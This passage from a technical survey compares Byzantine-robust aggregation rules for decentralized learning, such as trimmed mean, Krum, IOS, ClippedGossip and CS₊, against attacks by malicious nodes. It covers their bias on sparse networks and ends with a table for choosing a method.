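This applies most directly to rules that discard whole messages by distance. In the trimmed-mean example, node A held 3 in its first coordinate and received 1, 2, 4 and 5 from honest neighbours. Suppose A now discards the one message farthest from the average of all six values. If the attacker sends 90, A discards it and obtains 3, the honest average. If the attacker sends 5, the average of the six values is 3.33, so A discards the honest 1 and obtains 3.8, which is 0.8 above the honest average. Coordinate-wise trimming gives 3.5 in both cases, so testing it with a large false value overstates its robustness less.

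The results for IOS follow this pattern. Against sign-flipping and isolation, it did as well as plain averaging does without attackers. Against ALIE messages and copies of honest models, which are harder to tell from honest messages, it lost 9 and 3 points, respectively. A study that used only the first two attacks would have missed these losses.

An even sharper contrast appears in tests by Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, with 20 nodes in a ring-like network, each linked to its eight nearest neighbours. Two of the 20 were malicious. One of the attacks was inner product manipulation (IPM), in which attackers send the honest mean multiplied by a negative number. Sign-flipping is the same idea with a multiplier of $-1$. For nodes with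 two malicious neighbours, the accuracies were:

| Rule | No attack | Multiplier $-100$ | Multiplier $-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.8% | 94.6% | 10.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 94.4% | 95.1% | 87.1% |

The small attack reduced Krum's accuracy to chance, while the one 200 times larger had no visible effect. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues explain that the small message is not unusually far from the honest ones. The starting models may have made this worse. Each node began from its own random parameters, and two unrelated random models are farther from each other than either is from a message near zero. At least early in training, the false message could therefore have been the most central one, which Krum selects.

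Multi-Krum, which averaged two of the eight received models, held up much better. But neither rule brought the nodes together. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues measured agreement with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2},$$

which is 1 when all honest models are identical. For Krum and Multi-Krum it stayed below 0.6 under nearly every attack, so the disagreement was at least 40% of the models' average squared length. High accuracy with so little agreement suggests that many nodes were learning mostly from their own data. The data were evenly spread, which makes this possible, and the comparison included no nodes that trained alone, which would have settled the matter.

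In the same tests, the decentralized scores for trimmed mean probably don't measure the effect of trimming, because no values were trimmed. The tests set trimmed mean to remove 10% of the values from each end, which rounds down to zero with eight neighbours. Under a noise attack, it scored between 10.9% and 12.0%, almost exactly the same as plain averaging, even at nodes with no malicious neighbours. With a server and 20 participants, 10% means two values from each end, and trimmed mean scored 98.2% under the same attack.

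To avoid overstating a rule's robustness, Gaucher and colleagues tune the attack to that rule. For each honest node, they search for the strength $\zeta_i$ that maximises the difference between the filter's output and the correct sum over honest neighbours. If a large push would make the filter discard the message, the search finds a smaller one that gets through. They also centre each false message on the target node's own model instead of the network's average, because in a sparse network the average may be far from everything the node normally receives.

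### Isolating the effect of double stochasticity

A filter can lose accuracy because it discards the wrong messages or because the weights it gives the remaining messages favour some nodes. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these causes on a graph they call an octopus graph, again with ten honest and two Byzantine nodes and one digit per node. They compared FABA with IOS, and centred clipping with self-centred clipping. FABA and IOS discard outliers in similar ways, but FABA's equal weights, unlike those of IOS, are not doubly stochastic on this graph.

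| Attack | FABA | IOS | Centred clipping | Self-centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.26% | 90.19% | 89.26% | 90.19% |
| Sign-flipping | 89.26% | 90.21% | 32.20% | 32.24% |
| Isolation | 89.24% | 90.20% | 62.48% | 67.80% |
| Sample-duplicating | 89.09% | 89.82% | 89.23% | 90.24% |
| ALIE | 88.87% | 89.49% | 89.14% | 90.10% |

Without attack, both rules with unequal column sums scored 89.26% and both doubly stochastic rules scored 90.19%. Because the scores match within each pair, discarding and clipping probably had no effect in those runs, and the gap of 0.93 points probably comes from the weights alone. The gap is small, about 93 of the 10,000 images in MNIST's test set, and there are no repeated runs to show how much it might vary by chance. As a check, in the two-castle network, where FABA's weights are also doubly stochastic, FABA and IOS differed by at most 0.08 points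 under any of the attacks.

Disagreement between nodes does not explain the gap in accuracy. Without attack, the nodes using doubly stochastic rules were more accurate even though they disagreed about five times as much as the others. Both amounts of disagreement were tiny.

The bias can be substantial even when the gap in accuracy is small. With one digit per node, doubling a node's weight has the same effect on the objective as doubling the number of training images of its digit. A classifier trained on such an uneven mix still learns all ten digits, and changes its answer mainly for ambiguous images. Accuracy falls sharply only when a node's weight is so close to zero that the model fails to learn its digit. The same weights could matter much more when the answer is a number, as in the example of the star network that settled on 4 instead of 2.5.

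The result also does not carry over to every network. On the random network, IOS led FABA by only 0.09 points without attack, and trailed it by 0.69 points under sample-duplicating and 0.26 under ALIE. Under sign-flipping on the octopus graph, both clipping rules fell to about 32%, so doubly stochastic weights did not help once the rule itself had failed. Isolation widened the gap between the clipping rules to 5.3 points, which may mean that unequal weights can make an attack worse, but this is based on a single pair of runs.

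The comparison also leaves out trimmed mean and Krum. Trimmed mean loses 20 to 33 points under attack, mostly because of what the filter discards. This loss is so much larger than the octopus gap that correcting the weights between honest nodes would probably recover only a small part of it.

### Measuring the distance from the honest average

He et al. removed training from the problem. Two of their four honest nodes held 0 and the other two held 200, so the correct answer was 100 and the initial mean squared error was 10,000. Two Byzantine nodes attacked the two honest nodes in the middle with dissensus at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They varied the link weights to change the spectral gap $\gamma$ and the Byzantine weight $b$.

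Trimmed mean and the median had large errors even when $b$ was small and the network was well connected. A line of four nodes with the values 0, 0, 200 and 200 shows why. The second node receives 0 and 200 from its honest neighbours and $-10$ from an attacker. With equal weights and $f = 1$, it drops the $-10$ and the 200, which was its only information from the other half of the line, and stays at 0. The third node stays at 200 for the same reason.

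The attack has almost no bearing on this result. If the attackers sent nothing and the nodes kept $f = 1$, the second node would receive 0 and 200, drop both, and still not move. A control run with silent attackers would show this, but a reader who saw only the attacked run might blame the attackers.

A version of trimmed mean that accounts for the link weights did better, but not as well as ClippedGossip. ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to $b/\gamma^2$, as in He and colleagues' bound. Neither $b$ nor $\gamma$ alone predicted the error.

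They also trained digit classifiers with uneven data on a small-world network and a torus, each with two attackers. They left out Krum because it usually did worse than the geometric median. ClippedGossip did best across the attacks, and the geometric median came second. But the geometric median had failed on the dumbbell even without attackers, so a rule that does well on one graph may fail on another.

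Two of their other tests concern where the attackers are. In one, two attackers were inside a dumbbell but not next to the bridge. An ideal rule could still have passed information between the two groups, but trimmed mean and the geometric median discarded it because the groups had different data. In the other, five honest nodes formed a ring, and each had two honest and two Byzantine neighbours. Trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack, but adding one more attacker next to a single node ruined training for the whole ring, even though all five honest nodes had similar data. ClippedGossip withstood that test. On a dumbbell under a stronger dissensus attack, however, its accuracy fell as the Byzantine weight rose, until the average model of the whole network was worse than the average within either group.

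In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues ran a larger averaging test on the two honest groups of 13 that illustrated the connectivity limit. One group started near 5 and the other near $-5$ in the first of five coordinates. The researchers increased the number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node from 1 to 11, past that limit. After 100 rounds, the order in which the rules failed matched the theory's prediction. A rule that discards the largest differences failed before the limit, and the researchers' own clipping rule tolerated more Byzantine neighbours.

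When a small digit classifier was trained on the same network, the spectral heterogeneity attack did more damage than dissensus or ALIE to IOS, ClippedGossip and the discarding rule. This is evidence that earlier tests were too easy, since those rules had looked strong against the older attacks. The averaging results cover six random starts, but the training results come from one run each. Neither trimmed mean nor Krum was tested.

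When attackers corrupt links rather than nodes, a test of an algorithm such as RESIST should change which links are corrupted during the run, because corrupting the same links throughout would cover only the easiest case. The experimenter should also vary the number of filtering rounds per gradient step.

### The shortage of tests on larger models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models. Wu and colleagues used a linear classifier in 2022, and Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues used a small digit-recognition network in 2024. The largest model in Gaucher and colleagues' 2025 tests was a convolutional network with roughly a million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 by 16 honest nodes. In that experiment, test accuracy did not always follow the training loss, particularly under the dissensus and spectral heterogeneity attacks, so reporting only accuracy can miss part of the damage.

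Few tests from 2025 and 2026 attack decentralized training of much larger models. The language-model experiments of Anand and Pappas filter the integers that agents propose, so they are weak evidence about filtering millions of parameters. Larger models could be more vulnerable, since Krum's tolerance for a shift in a single parameter grows with the square root of the number of parameters. They could also be less vulnerable if nodes start from the same pretrained model and their parameters stay close together. Experiments on digit classifiers can't settle this, so an operator who plans to filter a large model would need to run the attacks on that model, using the operator's own network and data split.

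## Reducing the bias or replacing the filter

If tests show too much bias, an operator can start with easy changes that keep the existing filter, and replace the filter if those aren't enough. No option removes the bias completely when attackers are present.

### Local momentum

Momentum requires no extra communication, so it makes sense to try it first. Instead of stepping along its latest gradient, node $i$ steps along a running average

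$$v_i^{t+1} = (1-a)\,v_i^t + a\,g_i(x_i^t).$$

If the noise in successive batches is independent, the variance of this average settles at $a/(2-a)$ times that of a single gradient, or about 5% for $a = 0.1$. Honest models then differ less by chance, so a false message has to be closer to them to go undetected. Averaging requires storing one more vector the size of the model, and it reacts more slowly when the gradient changes.

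He et al. prove that momentum also speeds up training when there are no attackers. As in training with a server, momentum reduces batch noise but not heterogeneity.

### Bucketing

With bucketing, a node shuffles the models it received, divides them into groups of equal size, averages each group and filters the averages. Suppose it receives 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 and 8, and trims with $f = 1$. Without bucketing, it always drops the 8. If the random pairs are (8, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 5), their averages are 4.5, 1.5 and 5. The filter keeps the 4.5, in which the 8 has half the weight.

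Averaging the values in pairs before filtering halves an outlier's distance from the other values but reduces the random spread of those values by only about 29%, so the outlier stands out less. This doesn't help if the other neighbours already agree. At the bridge of a dumbbell graph, for example, pairing turns nine 0s and one 6 into four 0s and one 3, and the filter still drops the 3.

In the dumbbell test where each group had five of the ten digits, He and colleagues found that bucketing raised trimmed mean's accuracy above 50%, though it remained below ClippedGossip's. The geometric median gained only one percentage point. The accuracy of MOZI, a rule that tests each neighbour's model on the node's own data, barely changed.

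Bucketing also increases the effect of each false message, because one false message contaminates its whole group. A node with ten neighbours can normally use trimming with up to $f = 4$ false messages. If the messages are grouped in pairs, the filter receives only five inputs, and up to $f$ of them may still be false, so the limit falls to $f = 2$.

### Adding links

He et al. recommend adding random links. In their dumbbell-shaped network, an extra link made plain averaging and ClippedGossip converge faster, but the link alone did not help trimmed mean. When they also used bucketing, all the rules they tested exceeded 50% accuracy.

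For rules that discard neighbours, the position of the links matters more than their number. With two ten-node cliques and the W-MSR filter with $f = 1$, three links are enough for values to pass between the cliques if node $a_1$ in one clique has links to two nodes in the other, and node $a_2$ in the first clique has a link to one of those two. If the first clique starts at 0 and the second at 6, $a_1$ receives two 6s, can drop only one, and moves up. Then $a_2$ receives a 6 and the raised value of $a_1$, so it moves up too. The remaining nodes in the first clique receive raised values from both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and follow. If the three links instead joined six different nodes, the network would be only 1-robust and the cliques would stay at 0 and 6.

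Each new link carries two models per round, or about 245,000 numbers for the 122,410-parameter network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* points out that robust methods without a server have generally relied on complete or dense networks. Their communication grows with the square of the number of nodes. A ring of 100 nodes has 100 links, while a complete network of the same size has 4,950.

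Another way to spread information is to keep few links but change them at random during training. *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can give fast convergence even on extremely sparse networks. However, attackers can manipulate the neighbour-selection protocol to appear in disproportionately many neighbourhoods.

### Why push-sum is hard to secure

In a network without attackers, push-sum corrects for unequal column sums. Each node holds a value and a weight, which starts at 1. In every round, it splits both among itself and its neighbours, then adds up the shares it receives. Its estimate of the average is its value divided by its weight.

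On the line P–Q–R with the values 0, 6 and 3, equal splitting gives the values 2, 3.5 and 3.5 and the weights 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6. Dividing each value by its weight gives the estimates 2.4, 2.625 and 4.2. The values still sum to 9 and the weights to 3, so all three estimates converge to $9/3 = 3$, whereas equal-weight averaging would give 3.43.

The method depends on those totals, and filtering changes them. If P discards the share from Q, the totals lose a value of 2 and a weight of 1/3, because Q no longer holds them. The network then converges to $7/(8/3) = 2.625$, even though every node is honest.

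An attacker can also lie about the weight. Suppose Z sends P a value of 4,000 with a weight of 1,000. The ratio is 4, well within the range of the honest estimates, so a filter that compares ratios would accept it. The total value becomes 4,009 and the total weight becomes 1,003, so every node converges to almost exactly 4.

Wu and colleagues warn that push-sum and a related method, push-pull, are harder to defend because they require extra transmissions. *Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (2024) secures a version of push-pull by having nodes estimate, from observations over many rounds, which neighbours they can trust. Without such information, using symmetric weights from the start is simpler.

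### Discarding outliers with symmetric weights

Iterative outlier scissor (IOS), the rule that Wu and colleagues propose, still discards whole messages but keeps the Metropolis-Hastings weights $m_{ij}$. Each node does the following:

1. Put all received models and its own in a trusted set.
2. Compute the weighted average of the trusted set.
3. Remove the model farthest from that average, but never its own.
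4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has removed $f$ models.
5. Output the weighted average of the rest, after dividing by their total weight.

Suppose a node uses $f = 1$ and has these inputs:

| Sender | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The node itself | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 4 | 0.1 |
| D | 3 | 0.2 |
| Z (Byzantine) | 20 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 4. Z is 16 away from it, so the node removes Z. The remaining weighted values add up to 2.0 and their weights add up to 0.9, so the output is 2.0/0.9, or about 2.22.

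With ten neighbours and $f = 2$, the node computes 19 distances, compared with 55 for Krum. Wu and colleagues suggest first running a protocol that maps the network reliably, to stop Byzantine nodes from misreporting their number of neighbours.

To describe IOS with a matrix over honest nodes, Wu and colleagues return the weight of Byzantine neighbours to the node itself, as He and colleagues do:

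$$w_{ii} = m_{ii} + b_i, \qquad w_{ij} = m_{ij} \quad \text{for } j \ne i,$$

where $b_i$ is the total weight of the Byzantine neighbours of node $i$. Because $m_{ij} = m_{ji}$ between honest nodes, column $j$ sums to

$$m_{jj} + b_j + \sum_{i \ne j} m_{ij} = m_{jj} + b_j + \sum_{i \ne j} m_{ji} = 1.$$

The last step holds because the middle expression contains all the weights in row $j$ of the original matrix. The virtual matrix is therefore doubly stochastic, and its mixing error $\chi^2$ is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that IOS stays close to this matrix if $f$ is at least the number of Byzantine neighbours and each node's $f$ heaviest neighbours have less than a third of its total weight.

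"Close" still allows bias, because $\rho$ isn't zero. In the example, the matrix gives $0.5\cdot 2 + 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 4 + 0.2\cdot 3 = 2.2$, while IOS gives 2.22, even though it removed exactly the right message. The results differ because the matrix returns all of Z's weight to the node, whereas IOS shares it among all the remaining nodes.

The error grows if Z sends a value close enough to the weighted average to avoid removal. If Z sends 1, the weighted average is 2.1 and C's honest 4 is the farthest value from it, so IOS removes C and outputs 1.89, which is 0.31 below the matrix's 2.2. If attackers cause similar errors at most of the honest nodes, the network mean moves down by the average of those errors.

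### Shortening differences with ClippedGossip

ClippedGossip uses every neighbour but limits how far each one can pull. He and colleagues define

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_j m_{ij}\,\text{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i), \qquad \text{clip}(z, \tau) = z\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\right).$$

A difference shorter than the radius $\tau_i$ stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $\tau_i$. One neighbour can therefore move the node by at most $m_{ij}\tau_i$, whatever it sends.

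At the bridge of the dumbbell, the node at 0 discards its neighbour's 6 under trimmed mean and stays at 0. Under ClippedGossip, with a radius of 1 and a link weight of 1/11, it moves to 0.09. Plain averaging would move it further, to 0.55, but ClippedGossip still lets information cross the bridge. If the node at the other end uses the same radius, it moves down by the same amount, so the honest mean doesn't change. With different radii, the two movements may not cancel.

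Much depends on the radius. A very large one gives plain averaging, and a radius of zero stops communication. The proof that ClippedGossip works uses

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{b_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} m_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2}.$$

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) object in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that a node can't compute this without knowing which neighbours are honest, and a node that knew could ignore the dishonest ones. To compute it, the node would also need to know how noisy its neighbours' models are.

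The network P–Q–R with an attacker Z connected to P shows why the sum must leave out Byzantine neighbours. P holds 0, Q holds 6, and Z sends 294. P gives each of the three values a weight of 1/3. If the sum includes only Q, the radius is 6, so Z can add at most 2 to P's next value. If the sum also includes Z, the radius is about 294.06, so P doesn't shorten Z's message and moves to 100, as it did under plain averaging.

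In their experiments, He and colleagues instead set the radius from the distances to a node's closest neighbours. They report that this adaptive rule worked well in all their tests and that small changes in the radius made little difference. Gaucher and colleagues consider the radius very sensitive and point out that no theorem supports the adaptive rule. Both views of the radius's sensitivity can be correct, since a rule may tolerate small errors but fail with large ones.

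A fixed radius is riskier than an adaptive one, because the right value changes as the models become more similar. Wu and colleagues used a fixed radius of 0.3 in the tests where accuracy with both clipping rules fell to about 32% under sign-flipping. Those results are therefore weak evidence against clipping with an adaptive radius.

### A radius that nodes can compute

In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues proposed the practical clipped sum, or CS₊, which needs only an upper bound $b$ on the weight of a node's Byzantine neighbours. If every link has a weight of 1, $b$ is simply a number of neighbours, like $f$. Each node then:

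1. Computes the difference between its own model and each neighbour's.
2. Sorts the differences by length and takes the $2b$-th longest length as the radius.
3. Shortens every longer difference to that length.
4. Adds up the results, multiplies the sum by the step size $\eta$, and moves by that amount.

The limit on $\eta$ depends on the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the honest network, which the nodes don't know. They can instead use the largest eigenvalue of the whole network, which is at least as large. If they don't know that either, they can safely use twice the largest number of neighbours any node has.

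Suppose a node holds 3 and receives 1, 2, 4 and 5 from honest neighbours and 90 from Z. With $b = 1$, the radius is the second-longest distance, 2, so the node treats 90 as if it were 5. The differences add up to $-2 - 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 2$, and with $\eta = 1/5$ the node moves to 3.4. Discarding the longest difference would do better, leaving the node at 3, the honest average.

If Z sends 5 instead, CS₊ again gives 3.4, but discarding one difference can move the node to 3.8, as in the earlier example with node A. Clipping therefore does worse against the obvious attack but has a smaller worst-case error in this example. This is consistent with its lower robustness constant, which is 2, compared with 4 for discarding. ClippedGossip also has a constant of 4, even when its radius is set using knowledge of which nodes are honest.

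CS₊ doesn't always beat trimmed mean. In the complete network with honest values 0, 2, 4 and 6 and an attacker that sends 6, CS₊ with $\eta = 1/4$ gives new values of 4.5, 4, 4 and 3.5. This moves the mean from 3 to 4, while one round of trimmed mean moves it to 3.83. This network is just outside the range that the theorem for CS₊ covers.

Clipping also fails at a bottleneck. With $b = 1$, the bridge node of the dumbbell differs from one neighbour by 6 and from the other nine by 0. The second-largest difference is 0, so the clipping radius is 0 and the node ignores the other clique. Setting $b = 0$ would restore plain averaging, but it would also remove all protection.

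### Summing differences instead of averaging models

CS₊ has another advantage, which comes from step 4 and would remain with a different filter. Gaucher and colleagues point out that averaging neighbours' models on a sparse network gives a biased estimate of the mean, even with a robust rule. Step 4 avoids this source of bias by summing differences instead.

In the star network, where the hub holds 10 and the three leaves hold 0, equal-weight averaging settles on 4 instead of the correct average, 2.5. Each node can instead add up the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, then move by $\eta = 1/4$ of that sum. Each leaf then moves up by $10/4$ to 2.5. The hub differs from each of its three leaves by 10, so it moves down by $30/4$, also to 2.5. All four nodes reach the correct average in one round.

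This works because the two nodes on a link make opposite moves. Node $i$ moves by $\eta(x_j - x_i)$ because of node $j$, and node $j$ moves by $\eta(x_i - x_j)$ because of node $i$. These moves cancel in the network mean, however many neighbours either node has. Averaging divides each move by the node's number of neighbours, so the moves don't cancel when the two nodes have different numbers of neighbours.

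A node that drops a model from an average gives that model's weight to the remaining senders, whereas a node that drops a difference from a sum effectively replaces the missing model with its own, which it knows to be honest. The virtual matrix for IOS treats Byzantine neighbours the same way, so a node that dropped exactly the false differences would follow a doubly stochastic matrix with no error.

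In practice, one end of a link may shorten or drop a difference that the other end uses in full, and false messages can survive, so the mean can still move. Gaucher and colleagues bound its squared shift in one round by $2sb\eta$ times the disagreement, where $s$ is the rule's robustness constant. This bound is zero when $b$ is zero, whereas the star's bias under equal-weight averaging does not depend on attackers.

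The same idea applies to trimmed mean. Each node trims the differences separately for each parameter, averages those that remain, and multiplies the result by $d_i - f$, its assumed number of honest neighbours, to estimate the sum of the differences over its honest neighbours. This scaling corrects for unequal numbers of neighbours but doesn't recover unusual values that the filter drops.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) combines filtering with clipping. Each node first removes suspicious neighbours, then shortens the differences between the remaining neighbours' models and its own. Yang and Ghaderi prove that training approaches a point with a small gradient, and they report better results than existing methods under several attacks. The removal step can still discard an honest neighbour with unusual data, so the method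 needs the same tests as any other filter.

### When plain averaging is safer

All of these rules prepare for nodes that may send anything. Some threats are milder. In label poisoning, a node follows the protocol but trains on data with wrong labels, as when users of a social network mark harmful posts as safe. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that plain averaging with doubly stochastic weights can then beat robust rules, provided that the honest nodes' data are very different. They identify three situations where this can happen:

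- The fraction of poisoned nodes in the whole network is smaller than the largest fraction in any honest node's neighbourhood.
- The honest nodes are disconnected from each other once the poisoned nodes are gone.
- The honest network is sparse and some honest node has a high fraction of poisoned neighbours.

Write $\phi$ for the poisoned fraction of the network and $\phi_{\max}$ for the largest fraction in one neighbourhood, counting the honest node itself as a member. If poisoned gradients are about as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest gradients are, the squared gradient that remains after training is of order

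$$\phi^2 G_{\max}^2 \ \text{ for plain averaging}, \qquad \phi_{\max}^2 G_{\max}^2 \ \text{ for the best robust rules in the comparison}.$$

The robust rules here are those that return the shared value whenever more than half of their inputs are identical. They include trimmed mean, FABA and IOS, but not ClippedGossip.

Doubly stochastic weights explain the result for plain averaging. A poisoned node that follows the protocol has the same total influence as every other node, wherever it is in the network. Its bad data make up a share $\phi$ of the training objective. It also passes on its neighbours' models faithfully, so it can connect honest nodes that have no other link.

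Peng and colleagues tested this with a fan graph, where nine honest nodes form a line and one poisoned node is linked to all of them. Here $\phi$ is 1/10 and $\phi_{\max}$ is 1/3, so the two error terms are $0.01\,G_{\max}^2$ and $0.11\,G_{\max}^2$, ignoring constants. With equal weights instead of doubly stochastic ones, the poisoned node would have 10/44, or about 23%, of the total influence.

The experiments used a linear digit classifier and ResNet18, a larger image network, with the poisoned node reversing the order of its labels. When each node had its own classes, plain averaging was the most accurate rule on the fan network, while trimmed mean, FABA and IOS lost a lot of accuracy. When the data were evenly spread, robust rules such as IOS did better than plain averaging. FABA and IOS also did better on a two-castle network with moderately different data across nodes.

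Plain averaging is an option only if the operator can rule out false messages, for example because every node runs software the operator controls. A single node that departs from the protocol can still send 294 and control the average.

### Faster training on sparse networks

An operator who can't add links faces slow training as well as bias. Transient complexity measures this delay as the number of rounds before the effects of a sparse network fade and additional nodes speed up training as expected. *Decentralized Bilevel Optimization* (2024) shows that poor connectivity greatly amplifies the effect of heterogeneity during these rounds.

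Exact Diffusion corrects for differences between the nodes' data. Each node records how far the last round of averaging moved its model, and adds that movement to its next model before averaging again. Over time, these corrections offset the pull of the node's own data. *Removing Data Heterogeneity Influence Enhances Network Topology Dependence of Decentralized SGD* (2021) proves that the method shortens the transient phase with only one communication round per gradient step.

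If a robust filter makes an error, the recorded movement contains the error, and the node adds it again in the next round. *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (Li, Cao and Song, ICML 2026) introduces BRED, a method that limits this accumulation. BRED treats agreement between nodes as a constraint, and each node keeps a running correction, called a dual variable, that responds to disagreement. BRED scales down the updates to this correction so that each filtering error has less effect on later rounds.

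In terms of the spectral gap $\gamma$ and the Byzantine fraction $\phi$, Li and colleagues report these orders of transient complexity:

| Method | Few attackers | Part that depends on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier robust methods based on decentralized SGD | $\gamma^{-6}$ | |
| BRED | $\gamma^{-2}$ | $\phi^2\gamma^{-6}$ |
| BRED-M, with momentum | $\gamma^{-2}$ | $\phi^2\gamma^{-4}$ |

By these formulas, the extra dumbbell link, which raised the gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, would shorten the transient phase about 41-fold for the earlier methods and 3.4-fold for BRED, so BRED depends much less on extra links. This advantage is fragile because, ignoring constants, the attackers' part starts to dominate when $\phi$ exceeds $\gamma^2$ for BRED, or $\gamma$ for BRED-M. With a gap of 0.1, these limits are 1% and 10%. All these figures measure how soon training becomes efficient, not the bias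 that remains at the end.

### Trust built over several rounds

Filters that use only the current round can't take a neighbour's past behaviour into account. Several systems published in 2026 therefore keep a trust score for each neighbour.

What the score measures matters more than how many rounds it covers. If it measures only distance from other models, the children's hospital will look suspicious in every round, and more rounds will make its exclusion more certain. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) combines agreement with other nodes and stability over recent rounds, so a node with unusual but steady updates can offset low agreement with high stability. The method also permanently excludes nodes that send contradictory messages, which is evidence of cheating however unusual a node's data are. Its stability score can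 penalise an honest node whose data change quickly, and how the method behaves against attackers who adapt to the score remains an open question.

Trust scores also take time to become useful. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a network of 1,000 nodes, of which 20% were unreliable and failed 40% of the time. The scores took about 50 rounds to separate reliable nodes from unreliable ones, and until then the system did about as well as ordinary averaging. An attacker that behaves well until its score is high would be harder to catch than these randomly failing nodes, so a trust score should supplement a filter, at least early in training.

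Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, consider backdoors, in which a model behaves normally except when an input contains a secret trigger. An attacker can shape its model to pass a known distance test, so their nodes probe neighbours' models with private random inputs. The results are harder to fake, and the nodes use them to learn which neighbours are reliable. Probing takes extra computation, so Pan and Tang place the nodes that do it at hubs and bottlenecks.

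Excluding neighbours can bring back unequal column sums. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has nodes exchange adapters, small sets of added parameters that customise a language model. A node stops using a neighbour after repeatedly rejecting its adapters, but rechecks it periodically in case it was honest. If node $i$ rejects $j$ while $j$ still accepts $i$, the mixing matrix is only row stochastic, so the paper offers no convergence bound. In its tests, the method rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, and the loss on new data stayed within 0.012 of an ideal filter's. A low average rejection rate can hide rejections concentrated on a few nodes, since permanently excluding one honest node out of 20 amounts to only 5%.

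*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) instead assumes a doubly stochastic matrix after screening, and suggests obtaining it by making the trust weights symmetric or recalculating Metropolis-Hastings weights on the remaining links. Both ends of a link must then use the same weight, so a node that rejects a neighbour has to notify that neighbour. This corrects the influence of the nodes that stay connected, but a node rejected by all its neighbours still contributes nothing.

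### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. "Bound on $f$" means a reliable upper limit on how many Byzantine neighbours any honest node has.

| Honest network | Data | Expected attack | Bound on $f$ | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | Similar | Any false message | Yes | Trimmed mean with momentum | Setting $f$ too low |
| Well connected | Different | Any false message | Yes | CS₊, with IOS as a comparison | Subtle messages still shift the mean |
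| Well connected | Different | Any false message | No | ClippedGossip with an adaptive radius | No proof covers the radius |
| Sparse, without a clear bottleneck | Different | Any false message | Yes | More links, then CS₊; BRED if training is too slow | Communication cost; slow convergence with many attackers |
| Two groups with few links between them | Similar | Any false message | Yes | Trimmed mean within each group | The groups may learn different models |
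| Two groups with few links between them | Different | Any false message | Yes or no | More links between the groups, or verified identities at the bridge | No filter can tell which side of the bridge is honest |
| Sparse or disconnected | Very different | Wrong labels only | Not needed | Plain averaging with Metropolis-Hastings weights | One false message defeats it |
| Any, with a long training run | Different | Persistent misbehaviour | Yes | One of the filters above plus trust scores | Attackers may earn trust first; unusual honest nodes may lose it |
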